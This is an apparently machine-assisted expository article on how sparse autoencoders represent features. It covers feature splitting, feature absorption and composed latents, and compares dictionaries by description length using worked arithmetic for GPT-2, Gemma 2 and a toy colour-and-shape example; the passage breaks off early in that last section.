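# Feature splitting, feature absorption and compositional codes judged by description length

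## Sparse autoencoders and four ways to represent "red triangle"

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work. The internal state is hard to read directly, but many dictionary entries match something a person can name, such as Arabic script or mathematical prose.

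Trained dictionaries often differ from the list of reusable parts a person would expect. Some entries stand for a whole combination, some for a fine subdivision of a concept, and some for a general concept with unexplained gaps in it. If a network represents coloured shapes, a dictionary of reusable parts would have one entry for "red" and one for "triangle", and a red triangle would use both. One proposed standard for choosing between dictionaries is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the network's internal state using the dictionary. Whether this standard favours reusable parts can largely be settled by arithmetic, once some terms are defined.

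### Activations as sums of directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of $d$ numbers called an activation vector, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, which is a point in $d$-dimensional space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so every token of text (a word or a piece of one) yields 512 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text, such as one in that model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

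The linear representation hypothesis suggests reading directions instead of neurons. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "red", and on this hypothesis each feature has its own direction in the activation space. The activation vector is then a weighted sum:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is present. On most inputs, $a_j$ is zero for most features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) build their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* on this additive model. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives an example in which the vector for an elephant plus the vector for a pink ball is close to the vector for an image that contains both. A network can also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then have to overlap a little, but this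 does limited harm as long as few features are present at once.

The hypothesis may be only partly right. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, point to concepts that occupy curved regions of several dimensions, which no single direction can represent. For coloured shapes, the simplest assumption is that single directions suffice.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Nobody has a list of a trained network's features, so a sparse autoencoder has to estimate the directions from the activations alone. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a list of $m$ numbers, none of them negative:

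$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

Its second half, the decoder, turns that list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Each index $i$ refers to one latent. The encoder subtracts a constant offset $b_d$ from the activation, takes a weighted sum of the resulting entries, using row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ as the weights, and adds a bias. The ReLU function then replaces a negative result with zero, which gives the latent's amplitude $f_i$. A latent is active if its amplitude is positive. An active latent adds its direction $d_i$, a vector of length 1, multiplied by $f_i$, to the reconstruction.

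The width of the dictionary, $m$, is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-neuron layer. L0 is the number of latents active on one input, averaged over inputs. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites an open-source autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 with a width of 25,000 and an L0 of 65, for activations of 768 numbers. This dictionary has far more latents than the activation has numbers, and almost all of them are inactive on a typical input.

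The word "feature" has different meanings in different papers. Bricken and colleagues use it both for what the network represents and for the units of the dictionary. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, use "feature" only for what the network represents and "latent" for what the autoencoder has learned. Their usage is better here because all the problems come from latents that don't match features.

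Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following quantity small, on average over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger coefficient $\lambda$ gives sparser codes but worse reconstruction. The penalty uses the sum of the amplitudes, called the L1 penalty, in place of L0 because L0 is a count, which changes in whole-number jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The directions must have fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny amplitudes with huge directions, as Anders and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Other designs control the count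 directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the $k$ largest amplitudes on each input and sets the rest to zero.

The objective has no term for meaning, reuse, or how the network later uses the activation. If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, the one with fewer active latents is better by the sparsity criterion, however strangely its latents divide the inputs.

The encoder's weights are also not tied to the decoder's, so when a latent fires doesn't determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent can add the direction for "red" without firing on everything red. A description of a latent has to state both when it fires and what it adds.

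### The compositional code

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of images that each show one shape (circle, square or triangle) in one colour (red, green or blue). Olah (2023) had earlier borrowed a similar example from neuroscience in *Distributed Representations*. We assume that the network represents each colour and each shape as a separate feature, that a feature has strength 1 when present, and that the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A red triangle then produces the activation $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}}$.

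A compositional code has one latent for each reusable part. Two of its six latents are these:

| Latent | Fires on | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | every red image | $v_{\text{red}}$ |
| "triangle" | every triangle | $v_{\text{triangle}}$ |

Six latents cover nine kinds of image, and two latents fire on each image. Olah argues that a person can understand such codes part by part, even though the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. For example, someone who knows what the "red" latent does on circles also knows what it does on triangles.

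### Composed latents

A wider dictionary can give each combination a latent of its own. Anders and colleagues speak of composed features; since the units in question belong to the dictionary, "composed latents" is the more exact name. There are nine of them in the example, among them:

| Latent | Fires on | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| "red triangle" | red triangles only | $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{triangle}}$ |
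| "blue triangle" | blue triangles only | $v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{triangle}}$ |

(The table gives the contribution at full strength. The decoder stores the same direction at length 1, and the amplitude makes up the difference.)

On a red triangle, one composed latent adds the same vector that "red" and "triangle" would add together, so L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the reconstruction does not change. The L1 penalty also falls. Two latents of amplitude 1 contribute 2 to the penalty, but the diagonal between two perpendicular unit vectors has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the single latent needs an amplitude of only about 1.41. A commenter on the post by Anders and colleagues worked out this comparison, which holds for any two positive strengths $a$ and $b$ because $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ is always less than $a + b$. The dictionary grows from six latents to nine, but the objective does not penalize width.

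Equal reconstruction requires the two features to keep a fixed ratio of strengths, because a single latent has only one amplitude and can't otherwise match the activation exactly. Till (2024) states this assumption explicitly in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, when arguing that the sparsity penalty favours latents for common combinations. If strong reds sometimes come with faint triangles, a single "red triangle" latent leaves some error, and the dictionary needs several versions of it at different proportions.

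A dictionary can also contain latents for both a combination and its parts. For a dataset where some images have a red patch but no triangle and others have a triangle that is not red, Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a dictionary with three latents that never fire together: one for red alone, one for triangle alone and one for both. If red occurs with probability $p_R$, triangle with probability $p_T$ and the two together with probability $p_{RT}$, the compositional code has an L0 of $p_R + p_T$, and the three-latent code has an L0 of $p_R + p_T - p_{RT}$. With red in 30% of images, triangles in 20% and red triangles in 10%, L0 is 0.5 for the compositional code and 0.4 for the three-latent code. The three-latent code has this lower L0 only if the "red" and "triangle" latents do not fire on red triangles, and Till notes that the encoder needs inhibitory weights to prevent this.

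### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for when one latent in a narrow dictionary is replaced by several more specific latents in a wider one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general.

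To get splitting into the coloured shapes, let every red image be either scarlet or crimson, and let the network add a further direction for the shade on top of $v_{\text{red}}$. A narrow dictionary has a "red" latent and ignores the shade. A wide one has these two in its place:

| Latent | Fires on | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| "scarlet" | scarlet images only | $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{scarlet}}$ |
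| "crimson" | crimson images only | $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{crimson}}$ |

A crimson triangle now activates "crimson" and "triangle". L0 is the same as in the narrow dictionary, where "red" and "triangle" would have fired, but the reconstruction is better because it includes the shade. A dictionary could instead keep "red" and add latents for the shades alone. It would reconstruct just as well, but it would need two active latents for the colour instead of one, so training for sparsity favours the split dictionary. Jin and colleagues observe that the usual objectives penalize general and specific latents equally, so nothing keeps a concept in a single latent across different contexts.

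How harmful splitting is depends on the purpose. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) do not consider it necessarily a problem, because the pieces remain easy to identify and a researcher may want the finer distinction. In the example, anyone who needs all the reds can combine "scarlet" and "crimson".

Papers differ in how they use the names in the tables. Ayonrinde and colleagues call their three-latent code feature splitting, while *Tree SAE* (2026) lists composition as a separate problem. Composition and splitting differ in how the features depend on each other. Red and triangle each occur without the other, so "red triangle" is a composition. Crimson never occurs without red, so a separate latent for crimson is a case of splitting. The two can be hard to tell apart in real latents. Bricken and colleagues treat latents for the word "the" in ever narrower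 kinds of mathematical writing as splitting, but Till reads them as combinations of "the" with a topic, which would make them composed latents.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent survives but fails to fire on some inputs that have the general feature. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term, trace it to feature hierarchies, in which a specific feature never occurs without a general one. In their standard example, a latent that seems to detect words starting with "S" fails to fire on "short" because a latent for the word "short" already carries the "starts with S" direction.

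For the coloured shapes, let most reds now be plain, with crimson as the one special shade:

| Latent | Fires on | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | red images, except crimson ones | $v_{\text{red}}$ |
| "crimson" | crimson images only | $v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{crimson}}$ |

On a crimson image, the "crimson" latent adds what "red" and a latent for the shade alone would have added together. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent for the colour instead of two. A crimson triangle therefore activates "crimson" and "triangle" but not "red", even though the image is red.

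Absorption can be partial. Jin and colleagues consider a specific latent that takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general feature's strength. If the general feature has strength $a$ and the specific one strength $c$, in perpendicular directions, the L1 penalty on an input with both is

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{\alpha^2 a^2 + c^2}$$

With $a = c = 1$, the L1 penalty is 2 when none of the general feature is absorbed, about 1.62 when half is absorbed and about 1.41 when all of it is. The penalty keeps falling as the absorbed share grows, so L1 training favors absorption at every stage. L0 stays at 2 until the share reaches 1, because both latents remain active, and then drops to 1. A TopK autoencoder can use the freed slot for another feature of the same input, which lowers the total error.

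Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. Every image on which the "red" latent fires is red, so a person who inspects those images will label the latent "red" and trust it. They won't see the crimson images, because the latent doesn't fire on them. Chanin and colleagues worry about this most when someone wants a latent to catch every instance of a behaviour, such as deception by a language model.

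### The costs that sparsity ignores

Composed latents and absorption both score better on the measure used in training, and splitting scores better than keeping the general latent would. Even an absurd dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data would score well, because it reconstructs the data perfectly with an L0 of 1. A commenter on Till's post calls this maximal feature splitting and objects that it throws away all the structure in the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare it to looking up the nearest stored example.

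Such a dictionary is enormous, and it takes a long label to say which of its latents fired. L0 measures neither the dictionary's size nor the label's length. The minimum description length principle can count both, because it prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits to transmit. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose it as a replacement for sparsity in judging autoencoders, and Fel and colleagues use it to compare autoencoders with dictionaries built from groups of directions. Sparsity alone favors the codes that break up "red" and "triangle", but a count of all the bits may not.

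## What is counted in the description length

Judging a dictionary by description length means counting the bits a sender would need to transmit a network's activations to a receiver. The sender can shorten the message by exploiting a pattern in the data, but must first describe that pattern to the receiver. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best explanation is the one that minimizes the total length of the pattern's description and the message encoded with it. Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook is a standard account of the principle.

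### Two-part codes

The simplest scheme is a two-part code. One part of the message describes a hypothesis $H$, and the other describes the data $X$ to someone who already knows $H$:

$$L(H) + L(X \mid H)$$

A bent coin lands heads in 900 of 1,000 tosses. Sending the results at one bit per toss takes 1,000 bits. If the sender first states that heads come up 90% of the time, which takes about 5 bits, they can use a code that needs fewer bits for heads than for tails, and the tosses then take only about 469 bits. The sender could also state the complete list of tosses as the "hypothesis". The second part of the message would then be empty, but the first would take 1,000 bits, so memorizing the data saves no bits.

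The 469 bits come from a general rule. In an ideal code, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the average length is the entropy:

$$H = \sum_s p_s \log_2 \frac{1}{p_s}$$

For something that is either on or off, with probability $p$ of being on, we can write the entropy as $H(p)$. A "red" latent that fires on 30% of images costs $H(0.3) \approx 0.88$ bits per image. A latent that fires on one input in a thousand costs only 0.011 bits per input, because its silence is almost free. (Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender encodes many inputs together.)

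*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) treats the negative logarithm of a probability as a code length, so by Bayes' rule the hypothesis with the shortest two-part message is also the most probable given the data. Assigning a code length to a dictionary therefore amounts to assigning it a prior probability.

### The four parts of the message

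Ayonrinde and colleagues apply description length to sparse autoencoders. A sender wants to give a receiver the activations to within some tolerance. She sends the decoder once and then the state of the latents for each activation. She doesn't send the encoder, because the receiver can compute the reconstruction without it. A complicated firing condition therefore doesn't in itself add to the description length. A latent for "red, except crimson" takes no more bits to send than a latent for "red" that fires equally often.

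Fel and colleagues split the message into four parts. They state their formula for groups of directions, but for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, with $m$ latents of which $k$ are active, it becomes

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{m}{k} + L_\delta(f) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which latents fire. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ latents out of $m$, and the sender transmits the index of the choice. The second term is the number of bits for the amplitudes $f$, and the third is the number for as much of the remaining error $r = x - \hat{x}$ as the receiver needs. The last term is the number of bits needed to describe the dictionary, divided by the number $N$ of activations that share it.

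How many bits an amplitude needs depends on how accurate it has to be. Fel and colleagues use a standard result for bell-shaped distributions:

$$L_\delta(f) = \sum_i p_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\delta}\Big)_+ \qquad L_\delta(r) = \sum_a \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log_2 \frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\Big)_+$$

Here $p_i$ is how often latent $i$ fires, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its amplitude when it does, $\lambda_a$ is the variance of the error along its $a$-th principal direction, and $\delta$ is the squared error that the receiver tolerates in each direction. The plus sign turns negative values into zero, because nobody needs to send a quantity that varies less than the tolerance. An amplitude with 16 times the variance $\delta$ costs 2 bits each time its latent fires. (In their calculations Fel and colleagues use $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$, which is nearly the same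 for large variances and has no kink at the tolerance.)

For the dictionary, they charge

$$\frac{1}{N}L(D) = \frac{m(d-1)}{2N}\log_2 N$$

A direction in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ free parameters. Each takes $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits because, as Rissanen argued, $N$ observations determine a parameter only to within about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and any further digits would be noise. The same formula gives the 5 bits for the bent coin.

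No theory determines the tolerance $\delta$. Fel and colleagues set it by coarsening the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until the model performed worse. Image classification and segmentation hardly changed as long as the coarsened activations kept about 80% of the variance, but depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy. The right tolerance therefore depends on what the activations are used for. At the 80% level and the stricter levels they tried, groups of directions gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3 than single directions did.

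### Rules that count less

Other papers drop some of these terms, sometimes for good reasons. Ayonrinde and colleagues have no term for the error, because they compare only dictionaries that reach the same tolerance. They also ignore the dictionary cost. The bits for the latents grow with the amount of data, while the decoder stays the same size, so with enough data its share becomes negligible. What remains is the entropy of each latent, summed over all latents:

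$$DL = \sum_i H(z_i)$$

The variable $z_i$ is the rounded amplitude of latent $i$, and is zero when the latent is inactive. If latent $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ and its rounded amplitude then takes $B$ bits, its entropy is $H(p_i) + p_i B$. The sum over the dictionary is $\sum_i H(p_i) + L_0 B$, where $L_0$ is the average number of active latents. The first term counts the bits that specify which latents are active, and the second counts the bits that specify their amplitudes.

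This calculation needs the firing rate of every latent. For rough comparisons Ayonrinde and colleagues give an approximate upper bound that needs only the width and the L0:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Each active latent takes $B$ bits for its amplitude and $\log_2 m$ bits for its index. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but the dictionary usually has to be wider to reach the same error with fewer active latents, and a greater width $m$ lengthens every index. The best dictionary may therefore have an intermediate width and L0.

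That tension disappears under the rule in Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They assume the sender and receiver have agreed on the autoencoder in advance, so its parameters add nothing to the description length, whatever its size, and the rate is L0, the number of active latents. Identifying an active latent therefore adds the same amount to the rate whether the dictionary has a hundred latents or a billion. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead defines the rate as the expected L1 norm, which is the expected sum of the amplitudes.

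| Rule | Which latents fire | Amplitudes | Remaining error | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | $\log_2\binom{m}{k}$ | by variance relative to $\delta$ | sent down to $\delta$ | shared over $N$ activations |
| Ayonrinde and colleagues, summed entropies | $\sum_i H(p_i)$ | entropy of the rounded values | same tolerance for all | ignored |
| Ayonrinde and colleagues, upper bound | $L_0\log_2 m$ | $L_0 B$ | same tolerance for all | ignored |
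| Mencattini and colleagues | one unit per active latent | included in that unit | limited by a budget | agreed in advance |
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | free | their sum | limited by a budget | ignored |

The last two rules are L0 and the L1 norm, the sparsity measures used in autoencoder training. A composed latent lowers both, so at equal error it gives the shorter description under either rule. These rules therefore can't settle whether reusable parts give a shorter description. Only a rule that counts the bits needed to identify the active latents or to describe the dictionary can give the opposite result.

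### The arithmetic for GPT-2

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate their upper bound with the GPT-2 dictionary that has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. They allow 7 bits for each amplitude, an 8-bit number without its sign, since amplitudes are never negative. A name takes $\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 14.6$ bits, so the total is

$$65 \times (7 + 14.6) \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token}$$

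About 950 of these bits are for names and 455 for amplitudes. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, or 6,144 with the signs, which raw activations need. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, as the paper acknowledges, because the autoencoder reproduces only 93% of the variance.

However, the sender needs fewer than 1,405 bits. Sending 65 names one after another also sends their order, which the receiver doesn't need. Fel and colleagues' label term omits the order and comes to about 647 bits instead of 950. Summing the latents' separate entropies gives about 652 bits if all 25,000 fire equally often, and less if some fire more often than others. Adding the amplitudes brings either total to roughly 1,100 bits.

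The third case in the paper is a dictionary with one latent for every activation, so that L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues count one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Identifying a latent then takes $128 \times \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits. With 7 bits for the amplitude, the formula gives $1{,}999 + 7 = 2{,}006$ bits per token. The paper reports 13,993, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7. When a reader asked about this in the comments on the online version, Ayonrinde and colleagues confirmed that they had multiplied by the bits of the amplitude. They added that 1,999 would still be more than 1,405.

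With the corrected figure, the sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description length, but the lookup table's is only 1.4 times as long, not ten times. The lookup table's is also much shorter than the raw activation's, whereas the printed figure made it the longest of the three.

Even 2,006 bits is an overestimate, because it counts every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that no dataset contains. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens. A lookup table with one latent for each of those activations needs only 28 bits to name a latent. By the upper bound, it uses 35 bits per token, and it reconstructs every activation perfectly. If the dictionary's own bits are not counted, memorizing the data gives a description 40 times shorter than the sparse autoencoder's.

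Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary reverses this. With 768 dimensions and 300 million tokens, the formula of Fel and colleagues assigns about 10,800 bits to each latent's direction. The lookup table uses each direction once, so its dictionary adds the full 10,800 bits to every token. The sparse autoencoder reuses its 25,000 latents across all the tokens, so its dictionary adds only 0.9 bits per token. The dictionary can therefore be ignored when comparing dictionaries of ordinary size, but not when one of them grows with the data.

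Ayonrinde and colleagues partly guard against this because they recommend measuring error on test data when the dataset is small. A table of stored activations would do badly on text it didn't include. It would need entries for that text to stay within the tolerance, which is presumably why they count all possible sequences.

An extra latent has to save at least as many bits as the 10,800 it adds to the description length. If it fires on one token in 100,000, it fires 3,000 times in 300 million tokens, so it has to save an average of 3.6 bits each time.

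### Relabelling saves nothing

For binary latents, a compositional code's orderliness does not shorten the description, and neither does using one composed latent in place of two, as long as the sender codes all the latents jointly.

Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ be the on-off states of all the latents in one dictionary, and let $w$ be the same for another dictionary, possibly of a different width. Suppose that the two correspond one-to-one: whenever the first dictionary is in state $s$, the second is in state $g(s)$, and no two states that occur share the same $g(s)$. Then $P(w = g(s)) = P(z = s)$ for every $s$, and

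$$H(w) = \sum_s P(w = g(s)) \log_2\frac{1}{P(w = g(s))} = \sum_s P(z = s) \log_2\frac{1}{P(z = s)} = H(z)$$

Entropy depends on the list of probabilities and not on the names of the states. Take the dataset with red in 30% of images, triangles in 20% and red triangles in 10%:

| The image has | Probability | "red", "triangle" | "red only", "triangle only", "red triangle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.6 | 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
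| red but no triangle | 0.2 | 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| a triangle but no red | 0.1 | 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| both | 0.1 | 1 1 | 0 0 1 |

Both codes have the same four probabilities, so both have a joint entropy of 1.571 bits per image. They also give the same reconstructions.

In the classical theory of lossy compression, Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function gives the minimum information a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ must carry about the original $x$ to stay within a given error. This quantity also depends only on $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so it is the same for two dictionaries with identical reconstructions. Mencattini and colleagues start from this function but substitute L0 for it, which favours the dictionary with fewer active latents.

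Any real difference in bits between a compositional code and a code with composed latents must therefore come from somewhere else. One source is the amplitudes, since two active latents need two numbers where a composed latent needs one. A second is the error that a composed latent leaves when the two strengths vary independently. The dictionary cost is a third, because more latents mean more directions to send. (A clever sender could describe the direction of "red triangle" as the sum of two directions that the receiver already has, which would take very few bits. The formula of Fel and colleagues makes no allowance for this.)

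The remaining source is separate coding. When the sender transmits each latent without using the states of the others, the message is longer by

$$\sum_i H(z_i) - H(z_1, \dots, z_m)$$

Information theorists call this excess the total correlation. It can't be negative, because the joint entropy equals $H(z_1) + H(z_2 \mid z_1) + H(z_3 \mid z_1, z_2)$ and so on, and knowing the earlier latents never increases the entropy of the next one on average. The excess is zero exactly when the latents are independent.

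In the table, "red" and "triangle" occur together in 10% of images, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Coding them separately takes $H(0.3) + H(0.2) \approx 1.603$ bits, 0.032 more than coding them jointly. The other three latents never fire together, a much stronger dependence that the code itself creates. Coding them separately takes $H(0.2) + H(0.1) + H(0.1) \approx 1.660$ bits, 0.089 more than coding them jointly. With separate coding, the reusable parts therefore take 0.057 fewer bits per image than the other three latents, though a higher correlation between red and triangle can reverse the order.

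Coding such latents separately adds only a limited number of bits. Suppose that exactly one of $m$ equally common latents fires on every input. The joint entropy is $\log_2 m$ bits. Coding the latents separately takes $m\,H(1/m)$ bits, which is at most $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ bits more, however large $m$ is. The same limit holds when the frequencies are unequal. So separate coding alone can't rule out a lookup table with a million entries. This case also shows why the upper bound is only approximate. For binary latents with an L0 of 1, the bound is $\log_2 m$, slightly less than the summed entropies.

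### Independent additivity

Joint coding never takes more bits than separate coding, so using separate coding needs a justification. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify it by the needs of the person who reads the explanation. They require "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several latents that fire together should be just the explanations of the individual latents, put side by side.

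They argue that nobody could learn the dictionary if each latent's meaning depended on which others were active, because 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs and far more sets of three or more. The raw activation is the extreme case, since none of its numbers can be interpreted without the others. A linear decoder avoids the problem because every active latent adds its own vector regardless of which others are active. This also makes interventions predictable, since a person who switches off one latent knows what will disappear from the reconstruction.

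The authors conclude from this property that the description length of the whole code must be the sum of the latents' description lengths. This inference is weaker than they suggest, because how the sender encodes the bits has no effect on what the latents mean. A receiver could decode a jointly coded message and then read each latent on its own, and the explanation would still be additive.

The sum makes more sense as a model of how people use a dictionary. Someone who inspects the "triangle" latent usually looks at the inputs on which it fires, without first checking whether "red" is active. Such a reader can't use the fact that the two tend to occur together. The excess bits then measure the information about which latents occur together that a latent-by-latent description leaves out. But using the sum assumes this kind of reader, and one could assume another. Ayonrinde and colleagues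 make an exception for tree codes, in which the sender transmits a specific latent's state only when its general latent is active, because they consider a small tree easy enough to understand as a unit.

A later post, *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, gives a different reason for counting bits. It argues that one dictionary can offer several explanations of the same activations with equal L0 and equal error, and gives an example from a published autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2. The sparsity criterion cannot choose between these explanations. The post suggests using description length to make the problem well defined.

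### Looking for the shortest description

If description length can identify the right dictionary, it should be lowest when the dictionary is the right size. Ramirez and Sapiro used the minimum description length principle to choose between sparse coding models in 2012, work that Ayonrinde and colleagues cite. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic later looked for such a minimum in synthetic data. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposes defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", so that one calculation would determine both how many features there are and what they are.

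The note measures the "total information" in the codes and the dictionary together. The researchers sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, converted the frequency of each bin into bits and added up the bits for all entries. Unlike the later rule of Ayonrinde and colleagues, this measure includes the dictionary and uses one histogram for all latents, so it can't save bits when some latents fire more often than others.

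They tested the measure on synthetic data whose true factors they knew. They generated sparse vectors, projected them randomly into 32 dimensions and tried to recover them with dictionary learning, a classical method that alternates between improving the codes and improving the directions. They varied the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and plotted the error against the total information. The curves "bounced" when the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. Dictionaries of that size had the best combinations of low error and low information, and their directions were also closest to the true ones. The note presents its results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might show at a lab meeting. According to the note, finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to be found.

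A few months later the measure failed on a real model, the one-layer language model studied by Bricken and colleagues. They report that total information generally tracked neither sparsity nor how interpretable the latents seemed to them. Dictionaries with hundreds of active latents and a low error could have less total information than sparser dictionaries with a higher error. They gave up on finding a single number and relied on inspection by hand, the reconstruction error, the frequencies at which latents fired, and toy models. They give no figures, so it's hard to say what went wrong. One possible cause is the trade-off they mention between sparsity and error, since a total that includes the error can be lower for a dense code merely because the code is accurate.

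Ayonrinde and colleagues remove that trade-off by comparing dictionaries at equal error. Their autoencoders encode MNIST images of handwritten digits rather than a network's activations. The researchers first set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then trained autoencoders with many combinations of width and L0, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and kept those that reached this error. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest amplitudes across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

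Next they rounded the amplitudes as coarsely as the tolerance allowed. Using about 5 bits per active latent changed the error by only 0.0001, roughly the difference in error between the trained autoencoders. Finally they computed the entropy of each latent from the rounded amplitudes, summed these entropies and looked for the smallest sum.

The description length was lowest at an intermediate L0. In narrow dictionaries with a high L0, it rose in proportion to L0 because the amplitudes accounted for most of the bits. The latents were small spots that could belong to almost any digit, or dense patterns like principal components. In wide dictionaries with a low L0, most of the bits specified which latents fired, and many latents looked like complete digits from the dataset. At the minimum, the latents were longer line segments and strokes that several digits could share.

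This is the best direct evidence that the shortest description can consist of reusable parts, but it comes from one dataset at one tolerance, and the authors judged the latents by eye from random samples. Leaving out the bits needed to describe the dictionary matters more here than it would for a language model, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Every 1,000 latents would add about 104 bits per image under the formula of Fel and colleagues, which would move the minimum towards narrower dictionaries. This would further weaken the case for whole-digit latents, but it might also weaken the case for strokes relative to spots.

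For language models, nobody seems to have published a curve of this kind, with measured entropies for dictionaries of different widths at equal error. The 1,405 bits for GPT-2 are a bound for a single dictionary. The nearest measurement, in *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), uses no dictionary. The paper compresses GPT-2's internal states with trained models of their probabilities and counts the bits per token. It measures the damage by perplexity, which reflects how much worse the network predicts text, and finds that states from deeper layers need more bits for the same perplexity. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow a tolerance on the network's predictions instead of the squared error, which would be more relevant for a dictionary meant to explain what the network does.

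Published figures for L0 and error allow a rough estimate. Leask and colleagues list two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 latents, an L0 of 35.2 and an error of 2.72, the other with 1,536 latents, an L0 of 39.5 and an error of 2.22. At 7 bits per amplitude, the upper bound is 584 bits for the narrow dictionary and 695 for the wide one, a difference of 111 bits. If the required accuracy is so high that every direction of the error has to be sent, and the error shrinks equally in all 768 directions, the wide dictionary's lower error saves $768 \times \tfrac12\log_2(2.72/2.22) \approx 113$ bits under the error term of Fel and colleagues. The two dictionaries are then practically tied. With a looser tolerance, the narrow one would give the shorter description.

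The same paper lists two dictionaries for Gemma 2, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. L0 falls from 43.4 to 41.5 as the width doubles. The bound is 911 bits per token for the narrower dictionary and 913 for the wider one, whose error is about 8% lower. The wider one has the shorter description if its lower error saves more than two bits per token.

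## Separate colour and shape latents against one latent per combination

Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 or Gemma 2, so we can't tell from bit counts for their dictionaries whether reusable parts shorten the description. If we invent the data, we know the parts in advance. Suppose every image shows one of three shapes (circle, triangle or square) in one of five colours (white, red, green, blue or black), and all 15 combinations are equally likely. Anders and colleagues use these sets of shapes and colours to motivate their toy model. A compositional code has eight latents, five for the colours and three for the shapes. The alternative dictionary has 15 latents, one for each combination.

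### Why the parts should take fewer bits

The argument for eight separate latents depends on three assumptions. One is that colour and shape vary independently, so knowing the colour doesn't help to guess the shape. A sender then needs no extra bits to describe the colour and the shape one after the other, because $\log_2 15 = \log_2 5 + \log_2 3$.

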